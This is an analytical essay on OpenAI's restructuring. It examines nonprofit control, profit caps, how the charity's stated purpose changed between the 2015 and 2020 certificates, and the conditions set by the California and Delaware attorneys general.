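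Not for Private Gain argues that OpenAI's founders feared what would happen if a company that answered to shareholders built AGI, so they gave the job to an organization whose directors owed their duty to the public. When OpenAI later needed investors, it kept those directors in charge so that investors could provide money without deciding how OpenAI used the technology. On this view, commercial pressure cannot justify removing nonprofit control, because the founders established it to resist such pressure.

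If this account is right, it also weakens a claim for equitable deviation. The letter points out that in 2019 OpenAI said it was committed to its mission "regardless of how the world evolves". OpenAI had also foreseen that investors' interests might conflict with its mission, which could count against it as Girard's foresight counted against his trustees. But the comparison isn't exact, because Girard left instructions for his school to follow, while OpenAI promised to keep its mission but didn't promise to keep the same structure forever.

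The letter's best evidence is Altman's written testimony to the United States Senate in May 2023, where he said that OpenAI's structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission. He listed nonprofit control, directors' duty to the mission, a mostly independent board, profit caps, and a rule reserving AGI for the nonprofit to govern. By September 2024 OpenAI was planning to change much of this, and the letter asks what had happened in those 16 months. The testimony shows that OpenAI considered these features important, but a court would want to know whether they were essential, as it would with Barnes's choice of Lower Merion.

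The letter uses a hypothetical charity to explain why a fair price would not be enough. The charity's mission is to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial, and it controls the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If it had sold that control in 1943 to fund other good causes, it would have had plenty of money but much less influence over nuclear weapons. OpenAI's nonprofit would have been in a similar position under the December 2024 plan, which proposed that the nonprofit spend its money on health care, education and science. The plan also put no value on control. As OpenAI described it, the nonprofit would simply exchange its existing economic interest for shares.

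This was a strong objection to the December plan. Under *Oberly*, a charity may not do something that clearly threatens its goals, and the plan would have required a charity concerned with how AGI develops to give up its main means of influencing that development. *Queen of Angels* is a close parallel because the hospital wanted to give up the activity that defined it and spend the income on other good work. A Delaware court might have been less receptive than a California one, but even under corporate law OpenAI would have had trouble explaining how grants for education advanced its stated purpose.

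The letter is less persuasive on OpenAI's conduct. It cites reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests and did not give a safety team the 20 percent of its computing power that it had promised, but all of this happened while the nonprofit had full control. The letter partly acknowledges this problem when it says that stopping the restructuring would not be enough and asks for a more independent board with its own staff, its own budget and better information. The reported conduct is therefore a reason to strengthen the nonprofit's control, but it does not show that this control had been protecting the mission.

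*Not for Private Gain* also considers the argument that an American company should build AGI before a Chinese one. It answers that OpenAI could help another American developer instead of competing with it. This is possible in principle, but OpenAI would need to find a developer it trusted, and it might have more influence by remaining one of the leading companies.

### The former employees' brief

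On April 11, 2025, the 12 former employees asked the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief supporting him. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who also signed the Not For Private Gain letter, represented them. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* quotes their main claim that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission".

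The brief explained more clearly than the petition how control could be part of the purpose. The Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead, and keeping that promise could cost investors a great deal of money. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the brief argued that the promise would no longer be credible if OpenAI answered to shareholders, who would want it to race ahead and might accept less safety work to do so. A board that does not answer to investors can more easily make and keep such a promise.

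The former employees also said that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people who cared about safety, and that some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because of that structure. Their argument resembles the reasoning in *Queen of Angels*, where the court considered how the hospital had presented itself to the public. But the employees were not donors, and OpenAI paid them, often partly in equity. Their reasons for joining are evidence of what OpenAI said about itself, but weaker evidence of what its certificate required.

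One of the 12, Todor Markov, went further in a sworn declaration, which the journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) quotes in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. He claimed that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smoke screen" that placed no real check on its growth. Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot if Musk won. His claim is in some tension with the rest of the brief, because if the Charter had never restrained OpenAI, removing the structure behind it would have changed less than his colleagues feared. But it supports the petitioners' view that the nonprofit had already lost effective control.

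OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and that its mission would stay the same. This did not answer the objection at the time, because the December plan would have kept the nonprofit but taken away its control. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because, she said, it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she then had to decide. Her refusal is therefore little evidence of whether the brief's argument was right.

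### Which objections survived the May revision

On May 5, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control, which answered the main claim in the brief and the April letter. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again on May 12. It called the change a possible step in the right direction, but argued that the nonprofit might still be unable to ensure that the mission came first, even if it kept the power to choose directors.

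The April letter identified six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure. The May letter compared how those safeguards would fare under the two plans, assuming Delaware's default rules applied wherever OpenAI had not said otherwise.

| Safeguard in the capped-profit structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
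| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped and the nonprofit owns the excess | Reportedly no | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with and assist a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Unknown | Unknown |

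The most important surviving objection was about directors' duties. Not for Private Gain quotes the old company's operating agreement, under which duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". A PBC's directors must instead balance the public benefit against other interests, including stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's power to appoint the directors does not change their duties. If it dismissed a director for putting profit ahead of the mission, the replacement would have the same duties and the same facts to consider, and might feel obliged to make the same choice.

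This argument is right that the default rules no longer require OpenAI to put its mission first, but it probably exaggerates how much the balancing duty would restrict a director who cared about the mission. The law lets directors favor the mission in most decisions, and the nonprofit could look for directors who would.

The nonprofit's power would also be less direct than before. Not for Private Gain cites a 2005 decision in which Delaware's Supreme Court described shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect". A controlling shareholder that disagreed with a decision would normally have to replace the directors who made it, and by then a product might already be in use.

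The loss of power would limit the attorneys general, because they supervise the nonprofit's directors and not the PBC's. Only stockholders can enforce a PBC's public benefit, and Not for Private Gain says no reported case in more than a decade shows them doing so. The petitioners had objected to the same feature of Delaware law in April. They noted that PBC directors owe the public no duty to carry out the stated benefit, and that under the statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. These objections continued to apply because OpenAI still intended to create a PBC.

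Not for Private Gain proposed to fix the problem by making the mission the primary duty in the PBC's certificate and giving the nonprofit or another independent body the power to enforce it. OpenAI later accepted this kind of priority for the mission in safety and security decisions. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the concessions ensured that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". In November, Not for Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission".

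Part of the remaining disagreement is about who sits on the boards. Not For Private Gain warns that the power to appoint PBC directors would mean little if the people who hold it are mainly loyal to the PBC. On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board but not to the PBC's. That left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The overlap may weaken the Foundation's oversight, but it is hard to call it a change of purpose, because the Foundation could reduce it by appointing different people.

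The nonprofit has lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's old license excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could decide that OpenAI should not sell it at all. The license no longer excludes it, and the Foundation now has only its powers over safety and the PBC's directors. Not For Private Gain describes this as commercial goals moving "from means to end". The old right was closer to OpenAI's purpose than an ordinary rule about contracts or investments, because it determined who decided how to use the technology named in that purpose. OpenAI can reply that the Foundation may still stop a dangerous release. But the Foundation has less power to stop a safe release that would mainly enrich stockholders.

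### A simplified example of losing the caps

The May letter said little about the caps because it treated an enforceable duty to the mission as more important. But it warned that removing the caps could transfer extraordinary wealth from the public to investors. The size of the transfer depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth.

Suppose that investors and employees could together receive at most $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. The nonprofit then exchanges this right for 26 percent of the company's stock. In the table, "value" means the total the company eventually pays to all its owners.

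| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1 trillion cap is hypothetical, since OpenAI has not published the total. The example omits the nonprofit's own capped stake, the warrant it received in 2025, possible dilution from new shares, and the advantage of receiving money sooner.

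Under these assumptions, the stock is worth more to the nonprofit until the company's value reaches about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the cap is worth more. At $3 trillion, the exchange would cost the nonprofit $1.22 trillion, all of which would go to the other stockholders.

The nonprofit had to choose without knowing which outcome would occur. Suppose the company will be worth either $500 billion or $3 trillion. The old right would be worth more on average than the stock if the chance of the higher value was above roughly 10 percent. If the higher value was $10 trillion, a chance of 2 percent would be enough. A charity might still prefer the stock, because the old right would probably pay nothing. But a board that took AGI's economic potential seriously, as OpenAI's did, could not treat the old right as nearly worthless for that reason alone.

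The result also depends heavily on the size of the caps. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, its approximate value at closing, the old right would be worth more than the stock whenever the caps totaled less than $370 billion. The known caps are well below that, at a little over $10 billion for the first round and apparently $92 billion for Microsoft. The caps for other investors and employees, and the annual increases reported in the press, could have made the total much larger.

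The warrant would reduce the nonprofit's loss if the company became very valuable, but only a very large warrant would eliminate it. The Foundation would need 90 percent of the stock in a $10 trillion company to receive as much as it would have under the hypothetical cap. The Foundation's 2025 tax filing, as quoted by Slashdot, valued its rights to more shares at about a fifth of its existing equity, but outsiders would need the warrant's full terms to calculate how much of the loss it would offset.

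### Whether the caps were a financial means

In most charities, exchanging one financial interest for another would be an administrative matter. A trustee who sold a risky bond and bought stock would have changed an investment, and beneficiaries could object to a bad price without claiming that the charity's purpose had changed. OpenAI's board can similarly argue that the caps determined how much money the nonprofit might receive, but not how it had to use that money.

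Critics can answer that OpenAI's purpose is partly about who benefits from AGI. Not for Private Gain quotes Altman's remark that if OpenAI captured all future value, "that is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Brockman told Congress in 2018 that OpenAI's concerns included who would own the technology and where the money would go, and that "we think it belongs to everyone". If these statements describe the purpose, the caps both raised money for it and helped carry it out, by directing most of AGI's wealth to a charity for humanity in the case OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

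The Buck case offers some support for this view, because the court kept an unexpected fortune for the people Beryl Buck had chosen to help. OpenAI's caps on investors' returns likewise reserved an unexpectedly large gain for the public. But Buck had named Marin in her will, whereas OpenAI's board introduced the caps more than three years after the founding. OpenAI had no caps before 2019 because it had no investors, so a critic would have to argue that the caps preserved the older rule against private profit.

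Even Not For Private Gain treats the caps differently from control. In April it said that no sale price could compensate for losing control. But in November it said it would be pleased with the Foundation's financial stake if the stock and warrant together were worth about as much as the rights they replaced, though it thought this unlikely. That is a test of fair value, and it implies that the nonprofit could give up the caps for the right price without abandoning its purpose. Its demand that OpenAI disclose the warrant's terms follows from the same view, since outsiders cannot judge the price without them.

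The warrant could also affect the purpose by changing the Foundation's incentives. Not For Private Gain warns that a reward for reaching a tenfold share price within a set period would encourage the Foundation to favor speed when caution might be better. The old right also rewarded the nonprofit for enormous profits, so the conflict isn't entirely new, but the warrant adds a deadline.

OpenAI's argument that stock gives the nonprofit access to money sooner has some merit, because money for safety research may do more good before AGI arrives than after. A large payment that came only after AGI made OpenAI enormously profitable could help spread the benefits, but it would come too late to fund research into making the first AGI systems safe. A smaller, earlier and more certain sum could therefore serve the purpose better, even if the old right was worth more on average.

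The Foundation has begun to spend more. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI. Work on those harms fits OpenAI's stated purpose easily, but disease research fits less easily unless it helps people benefit from AGI. The April letter had raised the same objection to the December plan's promise to fund health care. The $1 billion is less than 1 percent of the $167 billion in assets the Foundation reported at the end of 2025, so most of the benefit of having money earlier depends on grants it has yet to make.

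## What the founding documents fix as the purpose

OpenAI and its critics both appeal to its founding purpose, but they often take the wording from different documents. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation states the purpose that binds its directors, and the board rewrote that statement on April 23, 2020. OpenAI has also described its mission in its 2018 Charter and on its annual tax returns. When OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in 2025 what the founders had intended, they quoted the Charter, published more than two years after the founding. Lawyers also call a certificate of incorporation a charter, and the California Attorney General's memorandum uses the word in both senses.

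The nonprofit created the capped-profit company in March 2019, under the 2015 certificate, and carried out the 2025 restructuring under the 2020 version, so a court might have to judge the two restructurings against different statements of purpose.

### The 2015 and 2020 certificates

The table compares the purpose article OpenAI filed in 2015 with the 2020 version. The 2020 wording comes from *Petition for Attorney General Action*, which quotes a brief by Delaware's attorney general, and *Not for Private Gain*, which quotes the phrase about private gain.

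| Subject | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| General type of purpose | Charitable "and/or educational" | Charitable |
| Specific purpose | "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial ..." | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Main activity | Funding | Conducting or funding AI research |
| Optional activities | None listed | Supporting efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology and "its associated benefits"; studying its effects on society; supporting policy research |
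| Expected result | The technology "will benefit the public" | The same |
| Release of technology | "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |
| Private gain | Not organized for "the private gain of any person" | Also refers to "the private gain of any person" |

The 2015 certificate defined the specific purpose as an activity, providing money, and mentioned the public benefit that the money was meant to serve only in the next sentence. Read literally, the specific purpose did not cover running a laboratory, which OpenAI did from the start, though the certificate also allowed any lawful act that furthered its purposes. In 2020 the board made public benefit itself the specific purpose, with research as one way of achieving it.

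The 2020 purpose allows a wider range of activities than the 2015 purpose but covers a narrower range of technology. A charity that tries to ensure a good outcome can write safety standards or advise governments, which a charity limited to funding technology cannot do. But the 2015 purpose covered every kind of artificial intelligence, so a grant for software that reads medical scans would have fitted it easily. The same grant would fit the 2020 purpose only if it had something to do with AGI.

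The words about private gain are a limit on the charity, not an end or a means. They rule out organizing the corporation to enrich someone, but they don't stop people from profiting from its work. The 2015 certificate's separate ban on private benefit is stricter, but it covers only the income and assets "of this corporation". OpenAI can argue that a subsidiary's payments to investors fall outside the ban, as long as the charity received fair value for what it put into the subsidiary.

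The open-source sentence is harder to classify. Its grammar makes openness a means, since the charity was to open source technology "for the public benefit". It also requires fairly little, because the charity had only to "seek" to do this "when applicable", and the certificate did not say who would decide when that was. A board would have ignored the sentence if it never considered releasing anything, but probably not if it considered releasing a dangerous model and kept it private. However, the sentence is in the article that states the charity's purposes, and the certificate dedicates all of the charity's property to those purposes. Barnes's trustees had the same difficulty with the words "Lower Merion", and Judge Ott still let them treat the location as a means.

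The 2020 wording requires even less. That year OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3 through an online service, which it described on its tax return as a private beta. That is a way to "distribute" a model, but it is not open source.

The 2015 certificate does not mention safety, and the 2020 version includes it only among the things that the charity "may" do. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* nevertheless calls safe AI core to the purpose under both versions. The Delaware Department of Justice later gave safety more weight than the certificates do, describing OpenAI's mission as one to be pursued "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". This reading is sensible because AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity.

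### Broad and narrow readings

Lawfare observes that a mission as broad as OpenAI's could presumably include any number of activities. On the broadest reading, the only end is that AGI benefits humanity. Openness, profit caps, control of the business and even the original nonprofit laboratory are all means to that end, so neither restructuring could have changed the purpose. The December 2024 plan might also have been permissible if the directors honestly believed that a richer company and a separate grant-making charity would do more good.

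One reason to doubt this reading is that a purpose allowing every structure gives a court almost nothing to enforce. The reading also prevents OpenAI from claiming that staying at the frontier is part of its purpose, because it treats everything except the final benefit, including building AGI, as a means.

Not for Private Gain reads the 2020 clause much more narrowly. It describes the purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity "rather than advancing" private gain, and it treats nonprofit control as fundamental to that purpose. The phrases about humanity and private gain come from the certificate, but the campaign added the words "rather than advancing" to join them. This makes protection from investors look like part of the purpose, when the certificate could equally be read as making it a limit.

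The timing of the amendment also counts against this reading. The board rewrote the purpose thirteen months after it created the capped-profit company, and could have added a requirement that the nonprofit control the business or own the profits above the caps. Not for Private Gain quotes no such requirement, though one would have helped its argument. A critic who wants to make openness part of the purpose has better support in the 2015 text, which at least mentions it.

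The word "ensure" supports a more persuasive argument for control. A charity can encourage good outcomes by giving money away, but to ensure them, or even make a serious attempt, it needs some power over what happens. OpenAI's nonprofit gets most of that power from controlling OpenAI. On this reading, control is still a means, but giving it up without a substitute would also mean giving up the purpose. The December 2024 plan fails this test because it offered no substitute. The 2025 structure has a reasonable chance of passing because the Foundation can still choose the PBC's directors and stop a dangerous release.

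The profit caps are less closely tied to the purpose, but critics can point to the 2020 clause, which refers to distributing AGI's "associated benefits" as well as the technology. If those benefits include wealth, a rule that sent most of an enormous profit to the charity was more than an ordinary investment term. But the phrase is in the sentence about what the charity "may" do, so it permits such a rule without requiring one.

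The choice between these readings could depend on where the case was heard. Courts in both Delaware and California interpret certificates much like contracts, according to Not for Private Gain. Delaware courts follow the plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts consider outside evidence if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. Altman's and Brockman's early remarks about investors would therefore be easier to use in California.

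### The Charter

OpenAI introduced the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission" and called it a strategy refined over two years. Both descriptions suggest that most of the Charter is about means. If so, the board could revise the promise to stop competing and assist another project without changing the charity's purpose, although it would need a good reason to abandon such a public commitment. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the PBC's certificate omits the Charter's commitments, and concludes that they do not legally bind the company.

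The Charter is more useful for interpreting the certificate. Its mission statement is almost identical to the purpose the board adopted two years later, in 2020, and it defines AGI, which the 2020 purpose clause does not. Its passage about fulfilling the mission by helping others also supports reading "ensure" as a duty to secure the outcome by whatever means work.

The Charter also helps to date the present mission. In testimony to Congress in April 2018, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, said its goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity". So OpenAI had been stating the mission publicly for two years when the board wrote it into the certificate in 2020.

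OpenAI (2025) went further in its answer to Musk's lawsuit, claiming that it has had "one mission" since December 2015. It did want AI to benefit humanity from the beginning, but its original certificate did not mention AGI, and its early descriptions of itself usually mentioned openness as well. The Delaware Department of Justice makes a similar leap when it describes the 2015 incorporation in language close to that of the 2020 clause.

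### The mission on the tax returns

The nonprofit must describe its mission or most significant activities on its federal tax return each year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Change in the description |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity "as a whole" without needing a financial return, help the world build safe AI, and share its plans openly |
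| 2018 | Drops the passage about community and openness |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | The mission is now to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds that AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Keeps only one sentence, that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

Willison writes that this description has legal weight because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. The description is evidence, since an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, but a charity cannot amend its certificate through a tax return. OpenAI changed the description five times between 2018 and 2024, and those edits did not change its legal purpose.

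The descriptions also did not reliably reflect the certificate. OpenAI's return for 2020 kept most of the old wording, although the board had amended the certificate that April. Elsewhere the same return described the mission as developing AGI that benefits humanity. OpenAI also answered "No" when the form asked about significant changes to its governing documents since the previous return. It may already have reported the amendment on its 2019 return; if not, the answer suggests it did not consider the change significant.

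The most widely discussed edit is the removal of "safely". Ebrahim sees it as a signal that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety, and argues that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). The 2022 and 2023 returns included the word, and earlier ones promised "safe" AI in other ways, so the 2024 return was the first to leave safety out entirely.

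The edit to the tax return did not change the legal purpose, because it made the return match a sentence that had been in the certificate since 2020. It also removed the claim that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which the 2015 certificate had never contained. Ebrahim's concern about accountability is more substantial, because the certificate lists safety only as something the charity may support. But the conditions the attorneys general set in 2025 require PBC directors to put the mission first on safety questions, which protects safety far better than a word on a tax return did.

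### Whether the 2020 amendment changed the purpose

The petitioners told California's attorney general that removing the open-source commitment was a significant change of purpose. OpenAI's lawyers replied to several of the petition's other arguments but did not address this one.

OpenAI could have made a good case. The charity still worked on artificial intelligence for the public benefit, and its old commitment to openness was weak. OpenAI had also begun to hold back technology before the capped-profit company existed. According to the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, it at first released only a limited version of GPT-2, in February 2019, because it feared misuse. This was a month before it announced the new company, and before Microsoft invested. The move away from openness therefore began before Microsoft's investment, though the investment may have sped it up.

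The petitioners' best evidence is what OpenAI told regulators. In its 2017 registration, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. It made the same point in its first tax returns. A California court following *Queen of Angels* would consider how the charity had presented itself, and these statements would support treating openness as something donors were paying for. But OpenAI expressed them as hopes, and a donor who also read the certificate would have found the words "when applicable". The 2018 return omits the passage about openness, but OpenAI filed that return in November 2019, after Microsoft had invested, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI gave up on openness before the investment.

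Those two words also make the amendment harder to explain as a safety measure, because they already let the board keep a dangerous model private. Removing the commitment made more difference to models that OpenAI could safely release but would rather sell. The board may only have wanted to avoid arguments about what "applicable" meant, but the amendment was commercially convenient.

The amendment still looks more like a change of means than of purpose. Both versions had public benefit from AI as their purpose. In the 2015 text, openness was a means to that purpose, and the board had considerable discretion over when to pursue openness. A court would have a stronger reason to disagree if donors had given money specifically for open-source research.

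### Gifts made before 2020

Most of the donated money arrived before the amendment. OpenAI reported $33.6 million in contributions for 2019 but only $2.7 million for 2020.

The 2015 certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the charity's property to the purposes in its third article. If this means the article as it stood when a gift arrived, the older money must still serve the 2015 purposes. If it means the article as amended, that money must serve the amended purposes. The word "irrevocably" favors the first interpretation, because under the second the board could redirect the property by a vote. But OpenAI's bylaws let the directors vote on changes to that article. Even under the second interpretation, the dedication would have had some effect, because it would have kept the property in charitable use whatever the article said.

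The petition cites *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, a 1953 California decision, to show that OpenAI could not use earlier donations for its new mission. The passage it quotes supports a weaker rule, that a charity may not divert its assets to non-charitable purposes. *Holt* helps the petitioners more, because the court there wrote that charities must use contributions only for "the purposes for which they were received in trust". Musk's claim about his own donations raised a similar issue but did not settle it.

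OpenAI can point to a bylaw that took effect on January 4, 2016, three days before the charity received its first assets. Under it, the corporation kept "complete control and discretion" over contributions unless the board decided otherwise. This makes it hard for a donor to argue that an ordinary gift came with unwritten restrictions. However, the bylaw is one of several rules about grants and seems mainly concerned with donors who wanted their money passed on to a particular recipient. Another of these rules allowed the board to reuse money from a withdrawn grant only within the certificate's purposes and "subject to any charitable trust imposed on such funds", so whoever drafted the bylaws evidently thought a trust was possible.

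The 2020 tax return lists no net assets with donor restrictions, so OpenAI did not regard any of its remaining money as a restricted gift. The older purposes may still apply, because accountants do not count a charity's general purposes as a donor restriction.

By then the cash was a small part of what was at stake. The nonprofit began 2020 with $30.8 million in net assets. Its year-end balance sheet listed no investments and less than $1 million in "other assets", so it assigned little or no value to the charity's interest in the capped-profit company. The Foundation exchanged that interest for its PBC stock in 2025. If a court traced the early gifts to that stock, the 2015 purposes could apply to at least part of a very large holding.

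Those purposes would restrict OpenAI less than critics might hope. The 2015 clause fits the 2019 restructuring fairly well, because putting research into a company that would develop and distribute AI was arguably a way of funding AI. The clause does not specify who must control such a company. It would, however, require the Foundation to seek to open source technology when applicable, and it would make grants for disease research hard to justify unless they involved AI.

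The 2025 agreements left this question open. The California Attorney General's memorandum preserves the mission "as currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate, and Delaware required the PBC to adopt the nonprofit's "current mission". Both therefore used the 2020 wording. OpenAI can accurately claim that the 2025 restructuring left its stated mission unchanged, but the board had already rewritten that mission in 2020.

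## What the attorneys general reviewed and required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware each investigated OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, negotiated conditions with the company and agreed not to object. Neither asked a court whether the restructuring changed OpenAI's purpose, and neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's press release mentions equitable deviation or cy-près. The conditions still show which parts of the old structure the two offices thought the nonprofit had to keep and which they would let it give up.

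### The two reviews

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on October 9, 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she wanted to stop the PBC's financial interests from diluting the nonprofit's "public safety mission", keep the nonprofit in control of the PBC, and ensure the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

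The nonprofit's certificate mentions safety only as something the charity may support, and does not describe a "public safety mission". Jennings's emphasis on safety helps explain why the conditions put the mission ahead of profit only in safety decisions. An official who had started from the words "benefits all of humanity" might have pressed just as hard on who would share the wealth that AGI creates.

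To judge whether the terms were fair, Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. This was sensible preparation for a possible lawsuit, because in *Oberly* the Delaware Supreme Court asked whether the foundation had received a fair price. But her office's announcement does not include Moelis's conclusions or a value for the nonprofit's old right to profits above the caps.

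California Attorney General Bonta relied at least partly on OpenAI's assurances. His memorandum lists among them that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. New York's statute, by contrast, required the Manhattan eye hospital to show that its terms were both fair and reasonable. The "or" in Bonta's memorandum may just be loose drafting. OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had its own independent advisers.

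Bonta had a separate basis to act under California's charity-supervision statute, which makes the attorney general responsible for ensuring that charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit, comply with their articles of incorporation. In paragraph 6 of the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in the state that "benefit the People of California". Having agreed to this, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue later that California has no interest in how the nonprofit uses those assets. The paragraph does not settle whether the assets are held in trust, and the memorandum describes the directors' duties under Delaware law.

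According to California Attorney General Bonta's office, it had by then been investigating for about a year and a half. OpenAI gave formal notice of the final transaction on October 10 and 13, 2025, and the two sides reached an agreement two weeks later.

California also had its own interests. The memorandum's introduction praises OpenAI for creating thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits for the state, and the first condition is that both the nonprofit and the PBC keep their headquarters there. The choice of state has no obvious bearing on a charity's mission to benefit all of humanity, but the condition does make it easier for California to keep supervising the charity. OpenAI may move if the nonprofit's board decides that the mission requires it.

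### What the conditions protect

Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the two agreements and lists where each appears. Almost every California condition has a counterpart in the Delaware Statement. The exceptions concern OpenAI's headquarters and its charitable assets in California. The Delaware Statement's rule for safety decisions, which Not For Private Gain quotes in full, matches California's almost word for word. The table uses the paragraph numbers of the California memorandum.

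| What the conditions protect | Main conditions | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose | The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and publishes the Charter; the nonprofit's directors must further the mission | 3–6 |
| Control of the company | The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them; six kinds of change need its written approval | 2, 7 |
| Safety decisions | PBC directors consider only the mission; the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases | 8–11 |
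| Independent judgment | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board; most PBC directors are independent; directors on both boards receive training | 14–16, 21 |
| The nonprofit's resources | The PBC provides staff, research and technology without charge | 13 |
| Outside oversight | Public annual reports, regular meetings with the attorney general, 21 days' notice of certain changes | 17–20 |
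| Other interests | Headquarters stay in California; OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others | 1, 12 |

Most of these conditions protect the nonprofit's ability to enforce the purpose rather than the purpose itself. The attorneys general accepted a large change in that ability. The nonprofit's board used to run the business, and now it chooses the business's directors and holds certain vetoes. An official might accept this change because they see control as only a means to the purpose, and think the nonprofit may change the means if it keeps an adequate substitute. But an official who doubted the whole plan might also accept it to get the best terms available without a trial. The conditions are therefore weak evidence of what either office thought the purpose required.

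No condition restores the profit caps, fixes the size of the nonprofit's stake or requires the nonprofit to spend a particular amount. OpenAI pledged $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks but set no timetable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The memorandum does not include the pledge.

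The attorneys general also let the nonprofit give up its sole right to decide when AGI has arrived. OpenAI had said that its nonprofit board would make that decision, and declaring AGI would in effect have ended the partnership with Microsoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an independent panel of experts must now verify any such declaration. Microsoft keeps some commercial rights through 2032 even if the panel confirms that AGI has arrived.

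The condition about the Charter is weaker than it first appears, because the California memorandum requires the PBC only to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use". The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and does not attach the text. If OpenAI edited the page, the parties could disagree about which version it had promised to follow. Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The paper values the condition partly for the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI.

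### The power over safety decisions

The strongest condition requires PBC directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". A director could not defend a risky release by citing the revenue it would bring in, but could still consider revenue in every other decision.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Fortune (2026), in a commentary on OpenAI's planned stock offering, notes that the PBC's certificate does not define the term. Delaying a model that could help someone build a weapon surely qualifies. A military contract is a less clear case, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

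The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and it can order the PBC to reduce a risk or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC is supposed to give it an "effective approval right, consistent with current practice". That practice comes partly from a board resolution of September 15, 2024, and OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract. The public therefore doesn't know how far the committee's powers extend, although Bonta should, because OpenAI had to send the contract to his office.

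Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information that PBC directors receive. This partly makes up for his not being a PBC director. The nonprofit's board can change the committee's authority after giving Bonta "advance notice", but the memorandum does not specify how much.

### What the nonprofit's board can still change

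The nonprofit's control over the PBC lasts only as long as it holds the Class N stock. Under paragraph 2, any decision to give up that stock "is in the control of the NFP [not-for-profit] Board." Giving it up would end the nonprofit's right to appoint directors and, under paragraph 7, its right to approve major changes to the PBC. The memorandum does not require the board to get the attorney general's consent or a particular price for the stock.

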